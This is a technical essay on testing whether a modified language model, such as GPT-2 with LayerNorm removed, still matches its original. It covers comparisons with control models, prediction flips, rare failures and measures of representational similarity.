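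A builder could mix the weights of two models and check whether the loss rises. This test suits models with a common starting point, because renumbering one model's neurons can make the mixture fail even though it doesn't change what that model computes. The test is also awkward for comparing a rewired model with its original, because the same weights compute something different once gates are added or LayerNorm is removed. The builder could instead mix two copies of the original that were rewired with different seeds. If the mixture has a higher loss than either copy, at least one copy probably works differently from the original.

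Training a model to match the original's outputs may not preserve the mechanism either. In 2025, Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Some of GPT-2's components were reorganized, compressed or missing in the smaller model, which often depended more heavily on the ones that remained. DistilGPT2 has half as many layers, so some reorganization was unavoidable, and a rewired model that keeps every layer may preserve more of the original mechanism.

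## Comparing outputs: single predictions, rare failures and new kinds of input

A researcher can check whether a rewired model makes the same predictions as the original without looking inside either network. If the two disagree on a prompt, the rewired model can't be used to explain the original's answer. On prompts where they agree, it might be, but she still has to compare their internals to find out.

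LayerNorm removal is a useful worked example because Baroni and colleagues measured each altered model against a control as well as against the original.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, took the smallest GPT-2 and replaced σ, the varying number that LayerNorm divides by, with a constant, its average over 16 passages of web text. He used a second constant for the first token of a passage and the markers between documents, where σ is much larger.

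He had to replace one σ at a time, because replacing them all at once made the computation fail or left the loss far above 20 nats. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. The values in attention were more sensitive to the change than the queries and keys, so he treated the values separately. At the end he also removed the special constants. The process took about two hours on one GPU.

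Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They begin with the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, continue with those for the queries and keys and then the values, and finish with the one before the logits. The average σ drifts during fine-tuning, so they keep recalculating it and freeze it only at the moment of removal. An early version of their method worked on the smallest model but not on larger ones, so they added an auxiliary loss, a penalty on top of the prediction loss:

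λ × mean of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation at each position just before the final LayerNorm, σ̂ is its average over all positions except first tokens and document markers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty still applies to the excluded positions, so it pushes their σ towards that average. This makes a constant a better replacement for σ, but it also removes a difference between tokens that exists in the original model, which is a drawback in a stand-in.

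### What a control model shows

As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 for the same number of steps on the same schedule, but left LayerNorm in place and used no auxiliary loss. Two of their comparisons show why this control matters. The second uses a version of The Pile without passages containing tokens missing from OpenWebText.

| Model | Small GPT-2 on OpenWebText (nats) | Large GPT-2 on the filtered Pile (nats) |
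|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 | 2.435 |
| Control | 3.013 | 2.507 |
| Without LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.516 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the small model's loss on OpenWebText by 0.067 nats compared with a control that was fine-tuned but kept LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm still has a loss 0.021 nats lower than the original's, because OpenWebText is also the training data and fine-tuning alone lowers the loss by 0.088 nats. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning does not close the gap with the control.

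In the large model, by contrast, comparison with the control makes removing LayerNorm look less harmful. The model without LayerNorm is 0.081 nats worse than the original, but the control is already 0.073 nats worse. Fine-tuning on a different kind of text accounts for nearly all of the difference, and the removal adds only 0.009 nats.

The difference from the control measures the effect of the rewiring. The difference from the original measures the total drift, which makes the model a worse stand-in whatever caused it. A researcher needs both numbers to tell how much of the drift comes from fine-tuning, which she can reduce by training for less time or on better-matched data.

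The control has to match the rewired model's training closely. Heimersheim's best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.900 nats on The Pile. A control with the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule reached 2.850, but one that trained for longer at a constant learning rate reached only 2.905. Compared with the second control, removing LayerNorm would have seemed not to increase the loss. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 nats has about the same effect on loss as a fifth of the model's parameters.

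Chance also produces differences. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) compares two ordinary models that differ only in their random seed. Their losses were 0.001 nats apart, but their accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, differed by 1.6 percentage points. Training a second control with another seed shows how much difference to expect from chance. Even one fixed model can give different answers when the software or the batch of inputs changes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the changed answers beyond this background level.

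### A procedure for comparing predictions

1. Run the original, the rewired model and the controls on the same text. At every position, give each model the same preceding tokens, even if it would have written something else, and save its logits.
2. Subtract the original's loss from the rewired model's at each token. Report the mean, the median and the extremes of these differences.
3. Calculate the KL divergence from the original to the rewired model at each position. Report the mean and the tail, for example the 99.9th percentile and the maximum.
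4. Count the positions at which the most likely token changes.
5. Compare how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each control in place of the rewired model, and break the results down by kind of text.

| Measure | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss difference | A general loss of skill | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Median and extremes of the loss differences | Rare disasters, and whether they dominate the mean | Changes among tokens that did not come next |
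| Mean KL divergence | Changes anywhere in the predicted probabilities | Whether the changes are spread out or concentrated |
| Tail of the KL divergence | Severe changes at a few positions | Many small changes |
| Share of changed top tokens | Changes in what the model would most likely write | Shifts in probability that leave the top token in place |
| Calibration error | Too much or too little confidence | Which predictions changed |

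None of these measures can detect a failure on a kind of input that the test text lacks.

It is safer to calculate small KL divergences directly from the logits at high precision. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that PyTorch's standard routine for it, part of a widely used programming library, is least reliable for the copies closest to the original, which are the ones researchers would most like to use.

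It also helps to plot each position's divergence against the original's uncertainty there, as *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) does. If the original gave two words nearly equal probability, a tiny disturbance can change which one ranks first. A change where the original gave its top word 99% probability is better evidence that the rewired model does something different.

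Baroni and colleagues report losses, confidence and calibration for their models without LayerNorm, but not KL divergences or how often the top token changes. Their results therefore show how well these models predict text, but not how often their predictions match GPT-2's.

### Three sequences in ten thousand

For GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the mean loss on The Pile rose from 2.44 to 130.2 nats after LayerNorm removal, which is far worse than random guessing. But the median loss per token rose only from 1.01 to 1.09 nats.

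Baroni and colleagues traced the difference to three of the 10,000 sequences in the test. These contained tokens such as tabs and page breaks, which appear in The Pile but not in the fine-tuning data. After one of these tokens followed a line break, the loss on single tokens rose to as much as 5 million nats. An average excess of 128 nats per token over 10.2 million tokens totals 1.3 billion nats, or more than 400,000 for each token in the three sequences.

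A loss this large is possible because nothing limits the logits any more. In the original, the final LayerNorm brings every vector to a similar length before the model turns it into logits. If the model divides by a constant instead, a vector that grows a thousandfold makes the logits grow a thousandfold too. When the model favours the wrong token, the probability it gives the correct one can then be arbitrarily close to zero.

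The mean overstates the damage to ordinary text, and the median doesn't reflect the very large losses on a few tokens at all. Even the range that covers 99.9% of tokens barely shows them, with an upper end of 48.6 nats compared with 43.0 for the original. On the filtered Pile, the model without LayerNorm has a loss of 2.40 nats, only 0.025 above the original's, because the filter removes the tokens that cause these large losses. That figure is fair for studying how GPT-2 XL handles English prose, but a researcher studying how it handles computer code, which is full of tabs, needs the unfiltered result.

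### Changed answers at equal accuracy

Most of the evidence on changed predictions comes from compression, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). Engineers who compress models have often judged them by average score too. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted *flips*, the answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

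Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so these change more easily. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, 5.0% of the right answers on a broad knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and its copy changes answers at these rates. The copy loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 become right, it gains about 26, so accuracy falls by only 0.4 points even though 5.6% of the answers flip.

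This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise it by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests. Someone judging a stand-in should count these changes too, although Dutta and colleagues reason that users may care less about them.

More recent work measures changes token by token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or slightly perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. It was also roughly proportional to the square root of the mean KL divergence, with a factor between 0.13 and 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At a mean divergence of 0.01 nats, this means that 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens change. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language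 Models* (2026) reports that all the models it tested kept their accuracy as long as the divergence stayed below this level, so accuracy can hold steady while about 5% of top tokens change.

The factor varies mainly because the same mean can come from many small divergences or a few large ones. By Almeida Felicio's figures, a copy that diverges by 0.01 nats at every position would change about 5% of top tokens, but one that diverges at only one position in a hundred, by 1 nat, can change at most 1%. She recommends total variation for comparing results across different texts, and counting the changed tokens directly whenever both models are available. Her conversions may not hold for a rewired model, because she tested very few copies that had been trained further and warns that fine-tuning needs its own check.

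Distance from the original is also different from quality. In one of Almeida Felicio's comparisons, two pruning methods moved a model equally far from its original on arithmetic problems. One cost it 33 points of accuracy, while the other gained it 5. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, explain this by splitting flips into gains and losses. On a test with *N* questions,

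new score = old score + (gains − losses)/*N*

One study examined 69 quantized copies of two recent models. Among the copies closest to the originals, KL divergence did not help predict which would score best, so it is a poor shortcut for an engineer choosing between them. It did track the total number of gains and losses, strongly for one model and moderately for the other. That is a point in favour of using it to judge a stand-in, since a gain is as much a departure from the original as a loss.

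Some published flip rates need recalculating. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B and its 6-bit copy both answered the same 68.2% of questions correctly on a science test, and concludes that the other 31.8% of answers flipped. But that 31.8% includes questions both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so the flips come to (80.8 − 68.2) + (71.0 − 68.2), or 15.4%. Even this may be too high. Scores dropped sharply between the originals and the 8-bit copies but hardly changed from 8 bits to 4, which suggests that the team tested the originals under different conditions from the copies.

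### Confidence and what controls it

A model can keep the same top token but give it a higher or lower probability. The entropy of its predictions is one measure of this, and is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, so the predictions became more confident.

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right 75% of the time when it is 80% confident, its error at that level is 0.05, and the overall figure averages these gaps. For GPT-2 Medium, the error rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original's error as 0.0019, but the confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is presumably 0.019. If so, the error less than doubled, whereas the printed figure would imply an eighteenfold increase.

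Baroni and colleagues give no control figures for these two changes, so fine-tuning may have caused part of them. They do give control figures for GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning seems to explain the whole drop in entropy on the filtered Pile. Entropy was 2.396 nats for the original, 2.381 for the model without LayerNorm and 2.358 for the control, so the control was the most confident of the three. Calibration error was 0.022 for both the original and the control, and 0.025 for the model without LayerNorm, so removing LayerNorm did make calibration slightly worse.

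Part of the explanation is a group of *confidence neurons* in the last MLP layer. They write large vectors into the residual stream in directions that barely affect which token scores highest. These vectors raise σ, which the final LayerNorm divides by, so all the logits shrink together. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top token a probability of 0.87. Halving them keeps their order but lowers that probability to 0.67.

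A constant divisor disables this mechanism. Ablating the three main confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers entropy by more than 3% and changes loss by about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating them changes neither. The neurons' weights look the same in both models, so a researcher could find them in the rewired model, ablate them, see no effect and wrongly conclude that they do nothing in GPT-2.

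Removing LayerNorm also changed how the model treats the first token of a passage. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of that token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, like the vectors of other tokens. Baroni and colleagues saw this change even in runs without the auxiliary loss, so that loss is not its only cause. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell less, from 55% to 45%.

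### An exact attribution of the wrong model

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm partly to improve *direct logit attribution*, a method for estimating how much each component contributes to a logit. The method treats the final σ as fixed. Suppose σ is 10 and a token's score before the division is 50, including 20 from one attention head. The logit is 5, and the method attributes 2 of that to the head. But without the head's output, σ might fall to 8, and the logit would be 30/8, or 3.75, so the head's true direct effect would be 1.25.

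In the smallest GPT-2, these estimates were off by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect, and in the control by 58%. Without LayerNorm, the error is exactly zero because the divisor is fixed.

Each of these figures compares an estimate with the true effect in the same model. The figure of zero means that a researcher can measure exactly what a head contributes in the model without LayerNorm. It doesn't show whether the corresponding head in GPT-2 contributes the same amount, and the confidence neurons show that a component's effect can disappear when LayerNorm is removed. Baroni and colleagues write that such proxies "should be used with caution". Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings would transfer to the original, though he thinks they might. His main aim was to understand any capable language model, which doesn't require the altered model to match GPT-2.

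### Simplified models on new kinds of input

All the comparisons so far depend on the test text. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones.

They began with sequences of nested brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is "}". They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. In tests, the models were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

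The models seemed to solve the task in two steps. The first layer works out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second layer in three ways, without retraining the model:

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the queries and keys vary most. The simplified model keeps only the first few and discards the rest.
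- Clustering sorts the queries and keys into groups and replaces each one with the average of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

The first two methods depend on data, and the team fitted them on 1,000 training sequences. With only four directions left, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. It agreed much less often on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied either simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

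The model with one-hot attention matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher relying on it would have made the opposite mistake and overestimated the original on deeper nesting. The original sometimes attended most to the right bracket but also gave too much attention to others, which one-hot attention prevented.

The errors suggest that the first two methods lost details the original needed for new cases. Even the original sometimes attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, as if it could only distinguish odd depths from even ones. A simplified model with eight directions made similar mistakes at familiar depths, but it also failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The strongest directions apparently held coarse information that was enough for most training examples, while weaker ones held the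 finer details.

The team then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The gap between languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy earlier text reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

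These were small models, and further training might help a rewired model recover some of what simplification removes. Fitting the simplification on a wider range of data might also narrow the gaps. Still, the bracket models passed a stricter test than matched loss by giving nearly the same answers as the original on individual inputs, and that was not enough to predict what they would do with new patterns.

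### Choosing inputs when the dangerous ones are unknown

An auditor often can't name the inputs that matter most, but she can start from what the rewiring removed. Fixing σ should do the most harm where the original's σ is far from the constant, so she can sort a large collection of text by that distance and test the texts where it is largest first. For sparse attention, she can look for passages that are longer than those used in training or where the original spreads its attention widely. She can also list tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, as Baroni and colleagues did after the failure on The Pile.

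Changing one property of the input at a time, as in the bracket experiments, shows which kinds of new input make the rewired model behave differently from the original. Length, nesting depth, language and subject matter are all easy to vary separately. Cases where the rewired model does better than the original should also count as failures, since the two models still differ.

Comparing two models requires no correct answers, so a computer can search automatically for disagreements on any text. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for inputs on which copies of one model at different numerical precisions respond differently. As a control, the same test with two copies at the same precision gave identical outputs. A search can show that a failure exists, but estimating how common it is requires a random sample.

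Catching rare failures takes a large sample. The severe failure in GPT-2 XL affected 3 sequences in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 sequences would miss a failure that rare about 74% of the time, and a test needs about 10,000 sequences for a 95% chance of catching it. In general, if *n* random inputs produce no disagreement, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/*n*, but only for inputs from the same source.

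If she uses some of the failures to retrain the rewired model, she needs fresh inputs to test the result. If the original misbehaves only when the input contains a phrase chosen by an attacker, random sampling and searching are both unlikely to find it. To rule out such a trigger, she would need evidence about the mechanism.

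## Comparing internal representations

If two models give the same answer to a prompt, the next step is to compare their internal activity. A researcher runs both on the same *n* tokens and records one vector per token at a chosen layer. This gives a table for each model, *X* for the original and *Y* for the rewired one, with a row for each token and a column for each unit. She can't compare the tables by subtracting one from the other, because reordering or rotating the units changes the numbers without changing what the network computes.

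*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures for comparing internal representations. Each measure is designed to ignore certain changes that are considered harmless, so it can't detect a real difference that takes the same form.

### Four measures

*Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) is the most popular. After subtracting each column's mean, it is

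CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, describe it in a more intuitive way. For each network, make a table of how similar every input is to every other input, then take the cosine similarity of the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if someone rotates a network's activity or multiplies all of it by a constant, and the two networks can have different widths.

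*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* measures the difference that remains, ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖, after applying the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings *X* closest to *Y*. Researchers often scale both tables to a total size of 1 first, so the distance runs from 0 to about 1.41. With this scaling, the distance is unaffected by the same changes as CKA, but the method also provides *Q*, which can convert one network's activity into the other's coordinates.

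*Canonical correlation analysis* finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which activity is most strongly correlated. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest score is the average of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activity leaves the score unchanged, even if the map stretches some directions and shrinks others. Supporters argue that the next layer's weights could undo such a map anyway. The survey also reports the main objection, that the score becomes meaningless when the vectors have more entries than there are inputs. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, so on 500 tokens almost any two networks of that width would match perfectly.

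*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use the other's activations. The experimenter joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of the other, the receiver, then freezes both and trains only a small map between them, usually a linear one. If the combined network does about as well as the receiver alone, the experimenter counts the two joined layers as compatible.

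CKA needs many inputs too. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random tables as the number of columns grows relative to the number of rows. For two tables of independent noise with *n* rows and *p* columns, CKA is about *p*/(*n* + *p*). With 768 columns and one row per token, that is 0.5 for 768 tokens and 0.01 for 76,800. Debiased CKA removes this error.

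### One large direction can hide ten differences

More data doesn't fix another weakness of CKA. Suppose two networks share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has ten further directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other network. The shared direction contributes 100² to the top of the formula and the other ten contribute nothing. On the bottom, each network has 100² + 10 × 1², so

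CKA = 10,000 / 10,010 = 0.999

Ten of the eleven directions have nothing in common, yet the score is almost perfect. The other measures give different answers for the same two networks:

| Measure | Result | Value for identical networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling | 0.43 | 0 |
| Share of one network's variance that a linear map from the other predicts | 91% | 100% |
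| Mean canonical correlation | 0.09 | 1 |
| Linear CKA without the large direction | 0 | 1 |

None of these is correct, because variance is a poor guide to importance. CKA is badly misleading if later layers rely mostly on the ten low-variance directions. Canonical correlation has the opposite fault, because it gives a direction of faint noise the same weight as one that carries most of the signal.

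Language models often have this kind of lopsided activity. In GPT-2, the first token's vector can be about nine times as long as the others, and removing LayerNorm shrinks it to an ordinary length. A vector nine times as long counts roughly 9⁴, or 6,600, times as much in the sums that make up CKA. Two ordinary GPT-2 models could therefore score close to 1 mainly because both have very long first-token vectors. A model without LayerNorm could score badly against its original because it lacks that long vector, even if the two matched on every other token.

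Such errors can also be deliberate. Davari and colleagues showed how to raise or lower CKA without changing the network's behaviour, for example by shifting a subset of the vectors.

### Which measures pass which tests

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks whose similarity could be judged on other grounds. Two of its six tests check whether networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or predictions. Three use groups of networks that should differ because of how they were trained, and check whether a measure scores pairs within a group as more similar than pairs from different groups. The last checks whether a measure scores nearby layers of one network as more similar than distant ones.

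These results are for BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. SVCCA is a form of canonical correlation that first discards low-variance directions. Jaccard similarity compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Tracks differences in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
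| Detects training on random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Detects reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Detects altered training text | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Orders the layers correctly | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

A score of 1 is perfect in every row. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half.

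The shortcut test matters most for judging a stand-in, because it checks whether a measure can detect that two models rely on different information. Groups of networks were trained on data with an added feature that gave away the right answer, more reliably for some groups than for others. CKA, the best overall measure for language models, separated the groups perfectly in an image classifier but did poorly in BERT. The tests cover only the last hidden layer of classifiers, and the ranking of measures might differ in the middle layers of a model that predicts text.

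### Stitching together networks that use different information

Stitching can easily succeed between networks trained on different tasks, though it seems more demanding than these measures because the receiver has to produce correct answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits. They then trained a stitch from the colour network into the digit network, using colour patches with each colour assigned to a digit. The digit network scored 99.0% on digits by itself. With the colour network as its sender, it scored 100% on the patches at every layer they tried, though none of the patches contained a digit.

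Stitching also worked without a sender network. The team generated ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to produce thousands of variations. These could be stitched into the digit network as well. The same method worked on a network trained on ImageNet. Its usual accuracy was 76%, but it classified the noise with 97% accuracy when the stitch entered before the third of its blocks, and with 100% accuracy from the fourth onwards. At earlier entry points, accuracy was below 5%.

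Smith and colleagues think the stitch works because the sender's activity forms well-separated clusters. A linear map can move the cluster for "red" to where zeros fall in the receiver, regardless of what produced it. When they spread the noise out so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

These experiments could be criticised for training the stitch on a task the receiver had never learned. But a network trained to classify by colour also passed when the images contained both the digit and its matching colour, which is the usual way to use stitching. In that test, some information about the digits' shapes may have leaked through the colour network. The team removed the digits to rule this out.

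In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch connecting the networks produced different activations that happened to work, rather than reproducing the ones the receiving network normally gets.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a fix. They adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activity in the sender as a real image does. They then train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own response to these artificial images, and test it on real ones. Suppose the sender relies on a coloured pixel that indicates the class, while the receiver relies on the shape of a cat. An artificial image can then produce almost the same activity in the sender as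 a cat photo without containing a cat. The receiver's response to that image is useless, so the stitch learns nothing from it that helps with real cat photos.

Under ordinary stitching, a network that relied on such pixels looked very similar to an ordinary one in the later layers. Under the new method, their similarity dropped to chance, while networks that differed only in their random seed remained more similar. This is good evidence that the method fixes the known failure, but Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and had no independent measure of true similarity. The search would need to be modified for text because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can.

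A successful stitch between language models would be stronger evidence of similar representations than one between digit classifiers, because it has to reproduce probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens in a huge variety of contexts, rather than just match ten clusters to ten classes. It still wouldn't show which information each model uses.

### The same picture from two different networks

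*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of networks with the same output but different internal representations. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and returns its colour, so it draws a single picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the underlying networks.

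The team rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Because every input is a position, the team could draw each neuron's activity as a picture too. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are disordered patchworks, with no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

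Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might hold the same tidy features as the evolved one in a rotated form. They looked at the directions of greatest variance instead of single neurons, and they changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

That answer is fairly convincing for the skull and the other two pictures studied. Extending it to language models is a bigger step, because the paper's evidence there is mostly analogies and some odd mistakes, such as GPT-3 adding up pencils correctly but not chickens. The evolved networks are also an unusual comparison, since people chose their ancestors over many generations, and no rewired language model has a history like that. Still, the trained network matches its target across the whole picture, more closely than any rewired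 language model matches its original, and it would be a very poor guide to how the evolved network draws a skull.

Differences in internal representations may also have practical effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained small networks on a series of symmetric functions. Penalizing hidden units that responded differently to *x* and −*x* made the networks forget less of what they had learned.

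### Rotations between separately trained transformers

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, deep linear networks learn the same representation up to rotation and scale, even if their architectures differ. Transformers are nonlinear, so the proof doesn't cover them.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) looked for such rotations in a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters, trained on sequences of brackets, and in nine copies of Pythia-70m that started from different random seeds. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one copy of Pythia. Each autoencoder produces a *feature dictionary*, a list of directions that can be combined to reconstruct the model's activity. The dictionaries failed on the other copies, with explained variance ranging from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer (1 is a perfect reconstruction,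 and 0 is equivalent to always predicting the average). McCann then used a single batch of text to fit one Procrustes rotation for each pair of copies at each layer. Rotating the other copy's activity raised the same dictionaries' explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

A researcher who applies one model's dictionary or probe to another without a rotation may wrongly conclude that the features are missing. The same can happen within a single training run. A dictionary from an early checkpoint of Pythia scored −0.86 on the final model and 0.73 after rotation.

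But reconstruction is an easy test. In the bracket model, random noise with the same means and covariances as the real activity scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as well as the activity itself. A rotation that aligned only the overall shape of the two clouds of vectors might therefore score nearly as well. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which is a clear improvement but far from a match.

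The fitted rotations are also statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann takes this to mean that each copy has the same content in randomly chosen coordinates. The randomness alone is weak evidence of shared content, since a rotation fitted between two unrelated clouds of points would also look random.

It is also hard to reconcile with another of McCann's measurements. Before any rotation, the directions that different copies' dictionaries use to rebuild activity already matched, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. In 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.2. The dictionaries may match because they started training from the same random values and stayed close to them, in which case the match is weak evidence about Pythia.

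*Steering vectors* are directions that an experimenter adds to a model's activity to change its behaviour, for example to make its text more positive. According to McCann's abstract, a rotation also lets them transfer between models, but the experiments applied them only without rotation. In Pythia, all three vectors disturbed the other copies more than the copy they came from. Rotating them first would be a sensible remedy to test.

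Two models can have the same representation up to rotation without sharing a mechanism. The bracket models made nearly identical predictions, but after McCann aligned them, the effects of ablating each component correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between models. With ten components, those correlations are imprecise, but they are well below the 0.99 McCann had set as the standard.

The study compares only models with the same architecture and training method, and the largest has 70 million parameters. It is therefore unknown whether a rotation would line up a rewired model with its original.

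### Measuring a rewired model

Which comparison to run first depends on where the rewired model's weights came from. If they came from the original, the two models' activations started in the same coordinates, so a researcher should first compare the vectors directly. She can then fit a Procrustes rotation on some of the text and measure the remaining distance on the rest. If the rotation greatly reduces the distance, the coordinates have drifted, and she will need to translate probes and dictionaries before using them on the other model. For a model trained from scratch with the same width, the rotation is the natural first step. If the widths differ, debiased CKA is a reasonable choice.

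Whichever measure she uses, she should include many more tokens than the vectors have entries, and report first tokens separately. Repeating the comparison without the few largest directions would reveal the problem in the variance example. If she adds a stitch, she should train it to reproduce the receiver's usual activity as well as its predictions. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a stitch that matches only behaviour can miss much of the natural variation in the receiver's activity. Larger trained bridges can more easily make two networks look alike, so they need even more checking.

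A score such as 0.95 means little without baselines:

| Model compared with the original | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| A copy fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of steps, without the rewiring | How much change comes from further training alone |
| An ordinary model trained from another random seed | How similar separately trained models are anyway |
| An untrained network of the same architecture | How much similarity comes from the architecture and the text |

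Suppose the rewired model scores 0.95 for similarity to the original, the fine-tuned copy 0.97, a model trained from another seed 0.80 and an untrained network 0.30. The rewiring has then changed little by this measure. If the model from another seed scored 0.96 instead, the rewired model would be no closer to the original than a model that never shared its weights.

Kornblith and colleagues used two of these baselines, a second seed and an untrained network, when they compared image classifiers trained with nine different loss functions. Most layers were about as similar across loss functions as across seeds, but layers in the last third of the network were less similar across loss functions. An average over all layers would have hidden much of this difference, which affected how well the networks' features worked on other tasks. A network trained with squared error matched the standard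 one on ImageNet, at 77.2% against 77.0%, but a simple classifier reading its last hidden layer recognized only 39.8% of food photos, compared with 74.6% for the standard network.

A low similarity score doesn't prove that two models work differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) argue in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that networks can represent the same features but mix them differently across their neurons, which makes the networks look less alike than they are.

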